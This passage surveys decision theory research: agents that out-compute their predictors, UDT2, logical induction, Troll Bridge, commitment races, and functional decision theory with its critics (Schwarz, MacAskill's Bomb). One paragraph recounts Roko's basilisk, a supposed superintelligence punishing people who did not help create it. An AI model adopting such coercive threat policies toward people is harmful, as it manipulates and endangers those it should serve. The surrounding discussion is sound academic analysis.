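Agreement is even harder with more players. Barasz and colleagues list as an open problem how three programs that can read each other's code would divide a fixed prize, which they lose unless a majority accepts the same split.

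## Uncertainty about mathematics and agents that out-think their predictors

The theorems about FairBot and PrudentBot assume that every program can search for proofs without a time limit. Real machines differ in how much they can compute, and in April 2010 Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which a UDT agent loses the million because it can compute more than its predictor. The problem comes from the "mathematical intuition" module, which Dai had left open in 2009. It was meant to supply probabilities for mathematical claims that the agent had not yet settled, but Dai's algorithm had no way to disregard a claim once the agent had settled it. Researchers then had to work out how to assign such probabilities and whether an agent should always act on what it has since proved.

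### An agent that simulates its predictor

In Drescher's problem, which forum members call "agent simulates predictor", the predictor does not run a copy of the agent. She reasons about it from what she knows of its decision theory and its computing power. The agent runs UDT and can simulate her completely. The boxes are the usual ones, and the problem unfolds like this:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what she predicted.
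2. Her prediction now has probability 1 for the agent, whichever choice it considers.
3. With the contents of box B settled, both boxes are worth $1,000 more than one, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor knows that the agent runs UDT and will simulate her. She can follow steps 1 to 3 without simulating anything, so she leaves box B empty.
5. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

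A simple program that always takes one box would get the million. The problem also looks fair by Yudkowsky's definition, because the predictor forecasts the choice correctly and bases the reward only on that choice.

One participant in the forum's discussion thought the case proved little. They argued that the predictor might as well be a rock with "two boxes" written on it, since her forecast is a fixed fact that the problem stipulates and the agent can look up. The reply was that the predictor, unlike a rock, reached her forecast by working out what the agent would do once it knew the forecast. She would have predicted one box for an agent that was sure to ignore that knowledge. The reply shows where the agent goes wrong, but it does not give a general rule for deciding which knowledge to ignore.

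A reader asked why the agent could not decide not to simulate the predictor. Slepnev answered that existing versions of UDT had no concept of "stop thinking", and that the challenge was to find a general theory that handled this case without special instructions.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* separates computing time from the strength of axioms. It uses Peano arithmetic (PA) and the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC). ZFC can prove that PA is sound.

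| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent's choice | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to a length limit | PA proofs of any length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| PA proofs of any length | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The agent that uses ZFC has too little time to trace the predictor's search, but it trusts her axioms. It can therefore prove quickly that she will predict one box if and only if it takes one box. It first looks for an action that yields $1,001,000 and finds none, then proves that one box yields $1,000,000 and takes it.

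The agent that uses PA has time to trace the predictor's whole search. If she fills the box, it proves that taking both yields $1,001,000. If she leaves it empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000 and finds nothing better. It takes both boxes either way, and the predictor can prove this in a few lines. A commenter noted that PA cannot prove the predictor's axioms consistent, so this agent has some reason not to trust her forecast. Even so, it proves that taking one box would yield nothing, although she would have put $1 million there for any agent she expected to take one box.

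Superior computing power can also hurt in bargaining. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human. A human who knows this writes 9, and the agent, predicting this, does best by writing 1.

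Dai found two harder variants within days of Drescher's message and later republished them in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. In one, Omega simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and fills box B only if the simulation takes one box within that time, while the real agent has 10^200 free steps to decide. In the other, Omega spends 10^100 steps predicting which of a million boxes the agent will pick, and puts $1 million in every box except that one. The agent has 10^50 more steps than Omega had, and gains by being hard to predict. Neither problem is decision-determined, since the payoff depends on how long the agent thinks or how predictable its thinking is. Yudkowsky's definition excludes such cases, but any real predictor has limited time, so a real agent could face them.

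### UDT2

In January 2011, Dai sent the private mailing list a proposal that made the length of deliberation part of the decision. His example was a Prisoner's Dilemma between two UDT agents. Agent A must answer within 10^100 steps, while agent B has a vastly larger limit. B is likely to simulate A while working out the consequences of its own options. If it does, it knows A's move and defects.

Dai thought A should instead rewrite itself as a program he called K. K simulates the original A and B, and cooperates if and only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit. If B finds out that A has become K, B can prove that A will defect unless B also becomes K in time, which gives B a reason to cooperate.

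In UDT2, as Dai named the theory, an agent chooses which program to become and when. Its mathematical intuition module runs continuously, and the agent interrupts it at intervals to ask, for every program T, what would follow if it became T now. It then becomes the program with the highest expected utility. One candidate is "keep thinking and ask again later". The two numbered copies in the earlier problem could also coordinate this way, by both becoming the program "return A if the number is 1, otherwise B", without being instructed to ignore their numbers until the end.

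In Drescher's problem, an agent of this kind could, before simulating anyone, become a program that takes one box. Dai believed that UDT2 solved the problem, though he skipped the details. The solution requires the module to give sensible answers when interrupted early, but nobody knew how to build a module that gave sensible answers at all. When Dai republished the message, he said he was no longer very happy with the idea.

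### A digit of pi instead of a coin

The same weakness appears in counterfactual mugging if Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi. An even digit counts as tails, when Omega asks for the $100, and an odd digit counts as heads. An agent that can't yet compute the digit gives each case a probability of 50%, so a policy of paying is worth as much as it was with the coin.

An agent may be fast enough to calculate the digit before it compares policies. UDT1.1 still updates on what it proves, so once the agent has proved that the digit is even, the module gives the odd case a probability of zero. The agent then refuses to pay because paying looks like a loss of $100, although a slower agent with the same code would have paid.

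The argument from reflective consistency applies here too. An agent that does not yet know the digit and expects Omega's offer would gain by rewriting itself to pay regardless of what it later computes. But while the coin could have landed heads, a world in which an even digit of pi is odd contradicts itself, so it is hard to say in what world the agent would have received the $10,000. In the comments on a recent post, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai wrote that updatelessness about ordinary facts fits well with the view that all possible worlds exist, but he found it unclear what picture of reality would make sense of updatelessness about logic.

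A 2023 draft report by Martín Soto, quoted in the same discussion, describes a more practical obstacle. Suppose the digit is odd, so Omega has to predict what the agent would do if told it was even. If Omega were using a coin, it could give a simulated agent the input "tails" and observe what it does. But a simulated agent told that the digit is even can calculate the digit itself and discover that it is odd. To prevent this, Omega would have to tamper with whatever part of the agent's thinking computes the digit, and there is no principled way to single out that part.

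Someone in the discussion suggested treating the calculation as an observation that could be mistaken. The agent that pays would then be allowing for a world where the digit is odd and the agent has miscalculated. This avoids impossible worlds, but it makes the agent's choice depend on how a malfunctioning version of itself behaves, and it leaves largely unspecified how that version would behave in other respects.

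### Priors over mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it is certain of, so it does not allow a slow agent to give a 50% probability to a digit being even. By that standard, the inspector of the two calculators should have been sure of the product from the start. *Embedded Agency* (2019) connects such idealizations with the habit of modeling an agent as outside its environment and larger than it. A machine that is part of the world it reasons about cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows.

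In 2012, Abram Demski proposed a prior over logical sentences. A random process draws sentences, favoring short ones, and adds each to a growing theory unless it contradicts what is already there. A sentence's probability is its chance of ending up in the theory. But checking for contradictions can take unlimited time, and the finished prior gives every theorem of the starting axioms a probability of 1. An agent still looking for a proof can use only an approximation.

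Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent, sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proved that an assignment of probabilities to sentences can still describe its own probabilities correctly to any finite precision, though not exactly. Their proof showed that such an assignment exists but gave no way to compute it.

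### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016) replaced consistency with the weaker requirement that nobody can make unlimited money from the reasoner's mistakes. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter account.

Each day, the reasoner puts a price on every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The reasoner will buy or sell shares at these prices, while a separate process keeps proving theorems. The traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. They must be efficient, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number.

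The reasoner is a logical inductor if *no efficient trader with a limit on its possible losses can make unlimited profits*.

Suppose the reasoner is asked every day about a new, distant digit of pi, and always charges 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If no efficient program can predict these digits, about one in ten will turn out to be a 7. A trader that sells one share at a time receives 30 cents and pays out 10 on average. If it waits for old bets to settle before making too many new ones, it can keep its risk bounded while its profits grow without limit. By definition, no efficient trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the inductor's prices for such digits must approach 10 cents. The price for any particular digit can move towards $1 or zero once the reasoner is able to calculate that digit.

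*Logical Induction* proves that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. For any trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm combines traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and finds prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. None of the combined traders can then exploit the market.

Several results follow from this single criterion. If an efficient program produces an endless series of theorems, a logical inductor learns to price each new one near $1 as it appears, even if its proof arrives much later. Given enough time, the inductor also learns from experience. It strongly trusts its own reasoning.

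Most of these guarantees concern the long run, so an inductor's prices can be absurd for any finite number of days. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. Still, logical induction was the first precise account of much of what Dai had wanted from his module.

Logical induction does not supply logical counterfactuals. An agent can use the market to estimate what would follow from an action by dividing the price of "I take this action and get this outcome" by the price of "I take this action". This is the conditional probability that EDT uses, extended to mathematical claims. Suppose the agent chooses daily between $5 and $10, and early prices imply that taking the $10 would be a disaster. The agent takes the $5 every day, so "I take the $10" is false each time, and a bet on what would follow from taking it never pays out. No trader can profit by correcting the mistake, so the logical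 induction criterion does not require the market to correct it. Spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem had the same effect on agents that search for proofs.

### Troll Bridge

The usual remedies are to have the agent occasionally act at random, or to give it a chicken rule, which makes it take any action it has proved it won't take. *Troll Bridge* describes a problem, due mainly to Sam Eisenstat, in which both fail.

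An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, which in the simplest version means that PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying off the bridge is worth 0, and the explosion is worth −10. The agent decides by proof search, as Slepnev's did. Let L be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

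1. Suppose that PA proves L, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing yields something better than −10.
3. Together with the proof of L, this means that PA proves the agent does not cross.
4. PA can also trace the agent's run and prove that it does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. Steps 1 to 5 show that if PA proves L, then L is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves L.

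The agent finds the proof of L and stays off the bridge. If PA is consistent, a program that always crossed would get 10.

It is strange that the agent is certain the bridge would have exploded, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Its refusal to cross is less strange, since an agent that acts only on proofs cannot know that PA is consistent. One commenter thought the reasoning sane when put in plain words: if I crossed, I must have proved that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. The post's author replied that a chess player considering a move should not start by assuming that she would have to be mad to make it. Otherwise she might avoid a good move only because it looks mad, even though it looks mad only because she avoids it.

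An agent that weighs probabilities also refuses to cross. It would accept a 1% chance of an explosion, since crossing would then be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8, but it treats the explosion as certain. In this version, the agent assigns probability zero to anything it can refute. A chicken rule makes it cross if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose again that L is provable and the agent crosses. The agent expects −10 from crossing, so only the chicken rule could have made it cross, and the troll destroys the bridge. L is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent would refuse to cross even if the payoff from an explosion were −0.000001 instead of −10.

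Like the chicken rule, random exploration makes the agent do things it would not otherwise choose, and the troll can punish exploration too. According to the post, which omits this proof, an agent that uses logical induction and explores may cross safely for a long time, collecting its 10 each round, until it finds the Löbian argument and never crosses by choice again. Another researcher doubted this and asked what would happen if a trader with most of the market's money favored crossing. The answer was that such a trader loses its money in versions where a proof sends the price straight to $1.

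A learning system that never reasons about proofs can cross the bridge if it starts out confident enough, so the problem is specific to agents that reason about their own logic. The post compares it to the smoking lesion because the agent treats its own action as evidence of an internal fault, then avoids the action so as not to have the fault. A chicken rule blocks the more common spurious proofs but not the one in this problem.

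*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) looks for an agent that crosses the bridge while still giving probability 1 to everything it has proved. One way, which the paper calls "easy", is to use counterfactuals other than conditional probabilities, so that a proof of L need not determine what the agent expects from crossing. Researchers must then explain where those counterfactuals come from, a question Yudkowsky's graphs left open. *Troll Bridge* did not claim that such cases were common, and offered the example as a test of theories.

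### Deciding from an early state

Another response is to let the agent keep learning but have a less informed version of itself choose its policy. Demski (abramdemski 2017) worked this out for logical induction in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. On day n, the agent uses the probabilities its inductor assigned on an earlier day, f(n), to choose a policy that covers everything it might have learned since. It then applies that policy using everything it now knows. If f(n) is the square root of n, an agent on day 10,000 chooses its policy using the probabilities from day 100.

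This handles the digit-of-pi problem. If the day-100 market could not compute the digit, it gives each parity a probability of about 50%, which makes paying the better policy. The agent therefore pays on day 10,000, even though it knows by then that the digit is even. In Drescher's problem, the early market can't simulate the predictor, so its estimate of her forecast can still depend on the policy. It can select the policy "take one box, whatever I compute later", and a predictor who can work out that choice fills the box.

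It is difficult to choose how early a market to use. If the digit was easy enough for the day-100 market to compute, the agent refuses to pay. With a function that grows more slowly, the agent pays for more such digits but takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. A very early market may imply that taking the $10 in the five-and-ten problem would be a disaster and choose a policy of never taking it, and the agent then never learns otherwise. Demski regarded this as a real trade-off. Richard Ngo suggested using a still earlier state, f(f(n)), to help choose how early to go, but that state may also be too early or too late.

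Critics have also asked whose goals the early agent should pursue. An agent that goes back to a point where it does not know who or where it is may not know what it cares about either. Giving it the present agent's utility function avoids this problem, but only by letting it keep one piece of later knowledge.

### Commitment races

An agent that decides from an early state can also take advantage of others. In Slepnev's number game, the human wins $9 because the agent takes her choice as given when making its own. Her choice therefore comes first in what researchers call logical time. This order can differ from the order in which the choices are made, because an agent can respond to a choice it has only predicted.

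Suppose two equally capable agents play, and each can either commit to 9 at once or think about the other first. Suppose also that two agents who both think first agree on 5 each. One agent's payoffs are then:

| | Other agent commits to 9 | Other agent thinks first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to 9 | $0 | $9 |
| Thinks first | $1 | $5 |

Each agent would rather be the only one that commits, but if both commit, they get nothing. In one equilibrium, each commits with a probability of 80% and averages $1.80, although two agents who thought first would get $5 each. Daniel Kokotajlo called this kind of situation a commitment race. Agents are under pressure to commit before learning anything about each other, including whether the other has already committed.

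In an early exchange about computing power and moving first, one participant thought it would be odd for agents to compete at being stupider, and added that an agent should ignore most threats of this kind. Such a policy discourages opponents who can foresee it. But it is an early commitment, and if the opponent has also committed without considering the agent's policy, both lose.

In discussions of conflict between AI systems, Soto had heard people say that some problem would not arise because superintelligences would "just be Updateless". He objected to this in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He thought it unlikely that a fully satisfactory way of being updateless exists, or that superintelligences would adopt one automatically. The number game supports his caution, because two agents in it can each follow the policy that looked best from their own early state and still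 fail to agree.

### Later versions and Dai's doubts

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel took a different approach to predictors with infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). They designed it for agents whose environment may simulate them, or may be unlike any hypothesis they can represent exactly. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. To represent Newcomb's problem, they treat each prediction as a possible environment and add an imaginary, infinitely large reward if the prediction is wrong. The worst case for any policy is then one in which the predictor was right. Taking one box has a worst case of $1,000,000 and taking both has a worst case of $1,000, so the agent takes one. The agent needs no logical counterfactuals for this, though its hypothesis must specify what the predictor is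 predicting.

Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, a series of ten posts, tried to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. Such agents cannot compare every policy when there are many possible observations. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* divides the value of an action into four parts:

- its ordinary effects on the future
- its effects on the past, through earlier predictions of it
- its effects on other branches, as in counterfactual mugging
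- a correction for the special power of early commitments, which the later agent would otherwise fail to take into account

Everything except the ordinary effects depends on measures of the action's influence. If we assume such influence is rare, the theory becomes more usable, because the agent can act normally most of the time and set a limited budget for the exceptions.

By then Dai had become less sure of the whole approach. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he wrote that he did not know "whether UDT is even on the right track". He thought philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had presented this work as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance.

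Dai was puzzled by values that refer to oneself. Before being copied, a selfish person might prefer copy 2 getting $20 to copy 1 getting $10, but copy 1 would later prefer to get the $10. UDT avoids this conflict because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and does not refer to "me". Humans seem to have self-referring values, and Dai did not know what they should do about them. He was also unsure where UDT gets the preferences it uses instead of probabilities in cases like Sleeping Beauty's.

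Another puzzle extends his earlier case, in which a CDT program exploits TDT programs, to a population of mostly TDT or UDT agents and a few CDT agents that nobody can identify. Random pairs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose 1% of the agents follow CDT, and each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 3 for defecting alone. The TDT agents cooperate and average 1.98, while the CDT agents defect and average 2.98. A CDT agent in this population would have good reason not to become a TDT agent or hand its decisions to one. The argument that self-modifying machines will abandon CDT therefore depends partly on which other agents they expect to meet.

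Dai also listed commitment races in logical time, the lack of a workable form of updatelessness about logic, and the choice between logical conditionals and counterfactuals. He added that humans cannot read their own source code and treat their resemblance to others as a mathematical question, as UDT assumes an agent can. As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of these problems. He had mostly stopped working on them and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical inquiry works.

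Work has continued without him, including the tiling results for UDT agents that Demski and colleagues sketched in 2025. Commenters on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* disagreed about whether these difficulties would matter in practice. One expected a superintelligence to reason informally, much as people do, without needing an exact theory of logical counterfactuals. Another replied that a machine with lasting control over the world would have to get its decision theory almost right from the start, because it would permanently ignore anything it had been built to ignore.

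## Functional decision theory and the philosophers' objections

Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) began to restate TDT and UDT for an academic audience. It contains two blackmail problems that later papers reused. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) introduced functional decision theory (FDT) as the organization's proposal for a general-purpose decision theory.

Two papers set out the theory. Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented *Cheating Death in Damascus* at a workshop on formal epistemology, claiming that EDT and CDT both face "fatal counterexamples". The *Journal of Philosophy* later published a revised version, Levinstein and Soares (2020), whose abstract drops the word "fatal". The longer paper is *Functional Decision Theory* by Yudkowsky and Soares. Schwarz refereed it for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but it had already been through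 one round and the editors rejected it. He published his criticisms in a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*.

### Subjunctive dependence

An FDT agent regards its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and returns an act. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behavior of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. Their example is two working calculators doing the same sum, like the pair in *Timeless Decision Theory*. A predictor's behavior can depend on the same function as the agent's even if she doesn't run the agent's program. She may use a mental model or notes on scratch paper, and her answer will match the agent's act unless she makes an error.

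Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator shows, what she writes depends on the output both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone does not create subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not change the color of the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's predictor to calculators with matching outputs, and the cancer-causing lesion to calculators with matching colors, so an FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

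An FDT agent imagines changing the output of its decision function and everything that subjunctively depends on that output, and it holds the rest fixed. In the notation used for the other theories, it calculates

EU(a) = Σₒ u(o) · p(o | do(F(x) = a))

and performs the act with the highest total. Here x is what the agent has observed, F is its decision function, and F(x) is a node for what the function returns when the observation is x. (F also takes the agent's beliefs and its graph as inputs.)

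FDT takes the node and the surgery on it from TDT, and for an agent that has observed nothing, its formula is the same as TDT's. It takes the role of x from UDT. An FDT agent uses x only to select the node on which it intervenes and keeps its probabilities the same, whereas a CDT agent that observes x revises them. Dai's algorithm likewise uses its input to identify which call it is answering.

### A full box in plain sight

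Yudkowsky and Soares obscure this point in one place. When they apply the formula to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which they credit to Drescher, they write the observation into it as if the agent were conditioning on it. Their arithmetic shows that it does not. In this version, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only that box *on seeing it full*. She is right 99% of the time, and an agent that sees an empty box B takes the $1,000 from box A. The FDT agent, looking at a full box, compares:

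- take only box B when it is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- take both boxes when B is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Both sums include cases in which box B is empty. An agent that conditioned on seeing the million would leave those cases out and find that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. FDT is therefore updateless, and an agent that follows it leaves the visible $1,000 behind.

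An agent using the formula chooses an act for its current observation, as in Dai's first version. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, as in UDT1.1, and that the difference seems to matter only in some multi-agent problems.

They defend leaving the $1,000 partly by appealing to the value of information. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in this problem, because it takes one box if it can't see the million and both if it can. An FDT agent never pays to avoid learning something, because it already acts as it would have committed to act.

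### Parfit's hitchhiker

The hitchhiker's problem has the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares price the ride at $1,000, value the traveler's life at $1,000,000, and assume the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. CDT and EDT agents would both refuse to pay once they reached the city, because they would already be safe. The driver therefore usually detects that their promise to pay is false and leaves them in the desert.

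If the driver errs equally often in both directions, an FDT agent standing at the cash machine compares these losses:

| On reaching the city, the traveler would | Chance of being left to die | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| pay | 1% | 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 |
| refuse | 99% | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |

An agent following functional decision theory pays the driver, and would pay any driver who predicts its behavior correctly more than about 50.03% of the time. The threshold is the same in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

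Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers still want to pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that the hitchhiker's story has moral overtones, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life, and conclude that such intuitions depend too much on wording to be trusted. A critic could reply that if gratitude explains why people would pay, their willingness to pay is not evidence for FDT, which is supposed to make even a selfish traveler pay.

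### Blackmail and other threats

Yudkowsky and Soares came to think that the smoking lesion was a confused test of EDT, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation would vanish. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem, and offer XOR blackmail from Soares and Fallenstein's paper instead. ("XOR" is the logician's "one or the other, but not both".)

An agent hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. She then sends the agent a letter if and only if exactly one of these statements holds:

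- There are no termites, and the agent will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and the agent will not pay.

The letter explains this rule. Suppose that one house in ten has termites:

| Agent's policy | Termites (10%) | No termites (90%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving a letter | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $100,000 |

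An EDT agent holding the letter reasons that paying would prove the house is free of termites and refusing would prove it is infested, so it pays the $1,000. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the agent pays even if it understands its own motives perfectly. A CDT agent refuses because paying doesn't get rid of the termites. An FDT agent refuses because its output affects only whether it gets a letter.

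The letter is not a real threat, since its sender has no power over the termites. In a companion problem, mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer can do harm. She has a program that will publish information damaging to both her and the agent, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts it, only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it. To avoid incriminating herself, she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. EDT and CDT agents both pay once the program is running, so they are worth blackmailing. An FDT agent refuses, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never starts the program.

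FDT recommends giving in to some threats. Suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter. At 0.11%, a policy of refusing costs $1,100, so the agent pays. It also pays a blackmailer who would have started the program whatever she predicted, because refusing would not prevent that threat. If the opponent may have committed first, FDT's recommendation depends on the unsolved problem of commitment races.

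In July 2010, a LessWrong member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had foreseen it but had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and the idea became known as Roko's basilisk. The theories do not straightforwardly support it, because the superintelligence would gain from punishing people only if their earlier choices had depended on an accurate prediction of what it would do. People who would ignore the threat give it no reason to adopt such a policy.

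### Death in Damascus

CDT also has trouble with predictors that don't reward a particular choice. Gibbard and Harper popularized a story in which Death tells someone in Damascus that he is coming for them tomorrow. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, Death has perfectly predicted where the agent will be. She values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. An FDT agent stays in Damascus, because Death will find her in either city and staying saves the $1,000.

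A CDT agent who expects to stay in Damascus believes that Death will be there, so Aleppo looks safer, but once she expects to flee, Damascus looks safer. Joyce proposed that she settle into a state of uncertainty in which both options look equally good. That happens when she gives herself a 50.05% chance of staying, and each option then seems worth $499,500, even though she knows that she will die either way.

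Someone now offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Letting the coin choose the city would give her an even chance of survival, worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, which is also $499,500. The CDT agent declines, because she calculates as if she already had that chance. An FDT agent values staying at $0, so it buys the coin. This is a stronger case against CDT than Newcomb's problem, since nobody can say that Death rewards irrational people. But Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists do not accept that CDT goes wrong in such cases.

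### Six theories

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates two ways in which FDT differs from CDT. The paper gives each variable in a causal graph a second node for the mechanism that sets its value. For a decision, this node is the agent's decision rule, and an accurate prediction depends on the rule instead of the act.

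A theory can condition on a choice, intervene on it in an ordinary causal graph, or intervene on it in a logical one. It can also evaluate acts in the light of what the agent has observed, or evaluate whole rules without conditioning on any observation. The combinations give six theories:

| Theory | Calculation | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on act and observation | One box | Both | Cooperate |
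| CDT | Intervene on act, condition on observation | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | As CDT, in a logical graph | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Condition on rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervene on rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | As updateless CDT, in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box because the predictor studied the agent's rule, so changing the rule would physically change the prediction. It still defects against a twin, because two programs compiled from the same source code are separate physical objects and changing one doesn't change the other. In a logical graph, the agent imagines the source code compiling differently everywhere, which changes the twin too. Not updating on the observation is therefore enough to explain FDT's choice with transparent boxes, but cooperation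 with a twin requires the logical graph or EDT's conditioning.

MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier theory that fit the updateful FDT row, although they note a resemblance to Spohn's work. TDT comes close, since a TDT agent intervenes on a computation's output but still updates its beliefs. Dai meant UDT to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues think its intended notion of dependence matches FDT's.

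They also suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion, and the information updateless EDT needs is easier to get. An EDT agent can learn the correlations it needs by watching similar agents, and a CDT agent can learn from experiments that assign acts at random, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would discover what depends on its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The theory still takes as given the graph of these dependencies, which TDT had no way to construct.

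The philosophers' two main objections concern different parts of the theory. The first is that it is wrong to leave a visible $1,000 behind. If this is right, all three updateless theories are wrong, including the evidential one. The second is that no fact settles which processes run the same function, which is a problem with the logical graph and so doesn't affect updateless EDT.

### Schwarz on verdicts

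Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin her victim, but who will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because the victim is already facing the threat and can't choose to avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

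Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT by its results, which revives the old dispute about fairness. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, because fewer FDT agents receive threats. But he prefers to compare agents that face the same choice, however they came to face it, and by that test the agent who pays the $1 does better.

His Procreation case raises a new difficulty. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, life with a child 20 and never existing 0. Suppose also that with probability r his father's choice depended on the same function as his own, and that otherwise his father would have had a child anyway. Under FDT, having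 a child is worth 20 and not having one is worth (1 − r) × 100, so he should have a child if r is above 80%. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and gets 100.

A reader replied that the story is contradictory if every ancestor reasoned the same way without error, since someone must have started the line by having a child without that reason. Schwarz answered that he meant the links to be imperfect, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. The outcome depends on somebody else's decision, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin. Defenders might call Schwarz's case unfair for that reason, but they count FDT's cooperation with the twin as a success.

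Schwarz proposes to get the benefits of cooperation by giving agents different values. In his version of the twins' dilemma, each prisoner gets one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A CDT agent that cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own never does worse by staying silent, and does better if the twin is silent too. A proud CDT agent that would rather ruin a blackmailer than pay her is also a poor target for blackmail. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz says that problem practically never arises in a world like ours. His proposal doesn't help a designer whose agent must serve goals someone else has set.

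### Bomb

The best-known objection to FDT comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. His *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes two open boxes, Left and Right, of which the player must take one. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but it contains a live bomb that will burn the player slowly to death.

A long-dead predictor simulated the player to predict which box the player would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she left it empty. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. The player is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

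CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent compares the two outputs from before the prediction:

- take Left: a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death
- take Right: a certain loss of $100

An agent following functional decision theory takes Left and burns to death, unless it considers that death worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill argues that this choice violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain of each option's outcome to choose the better one.

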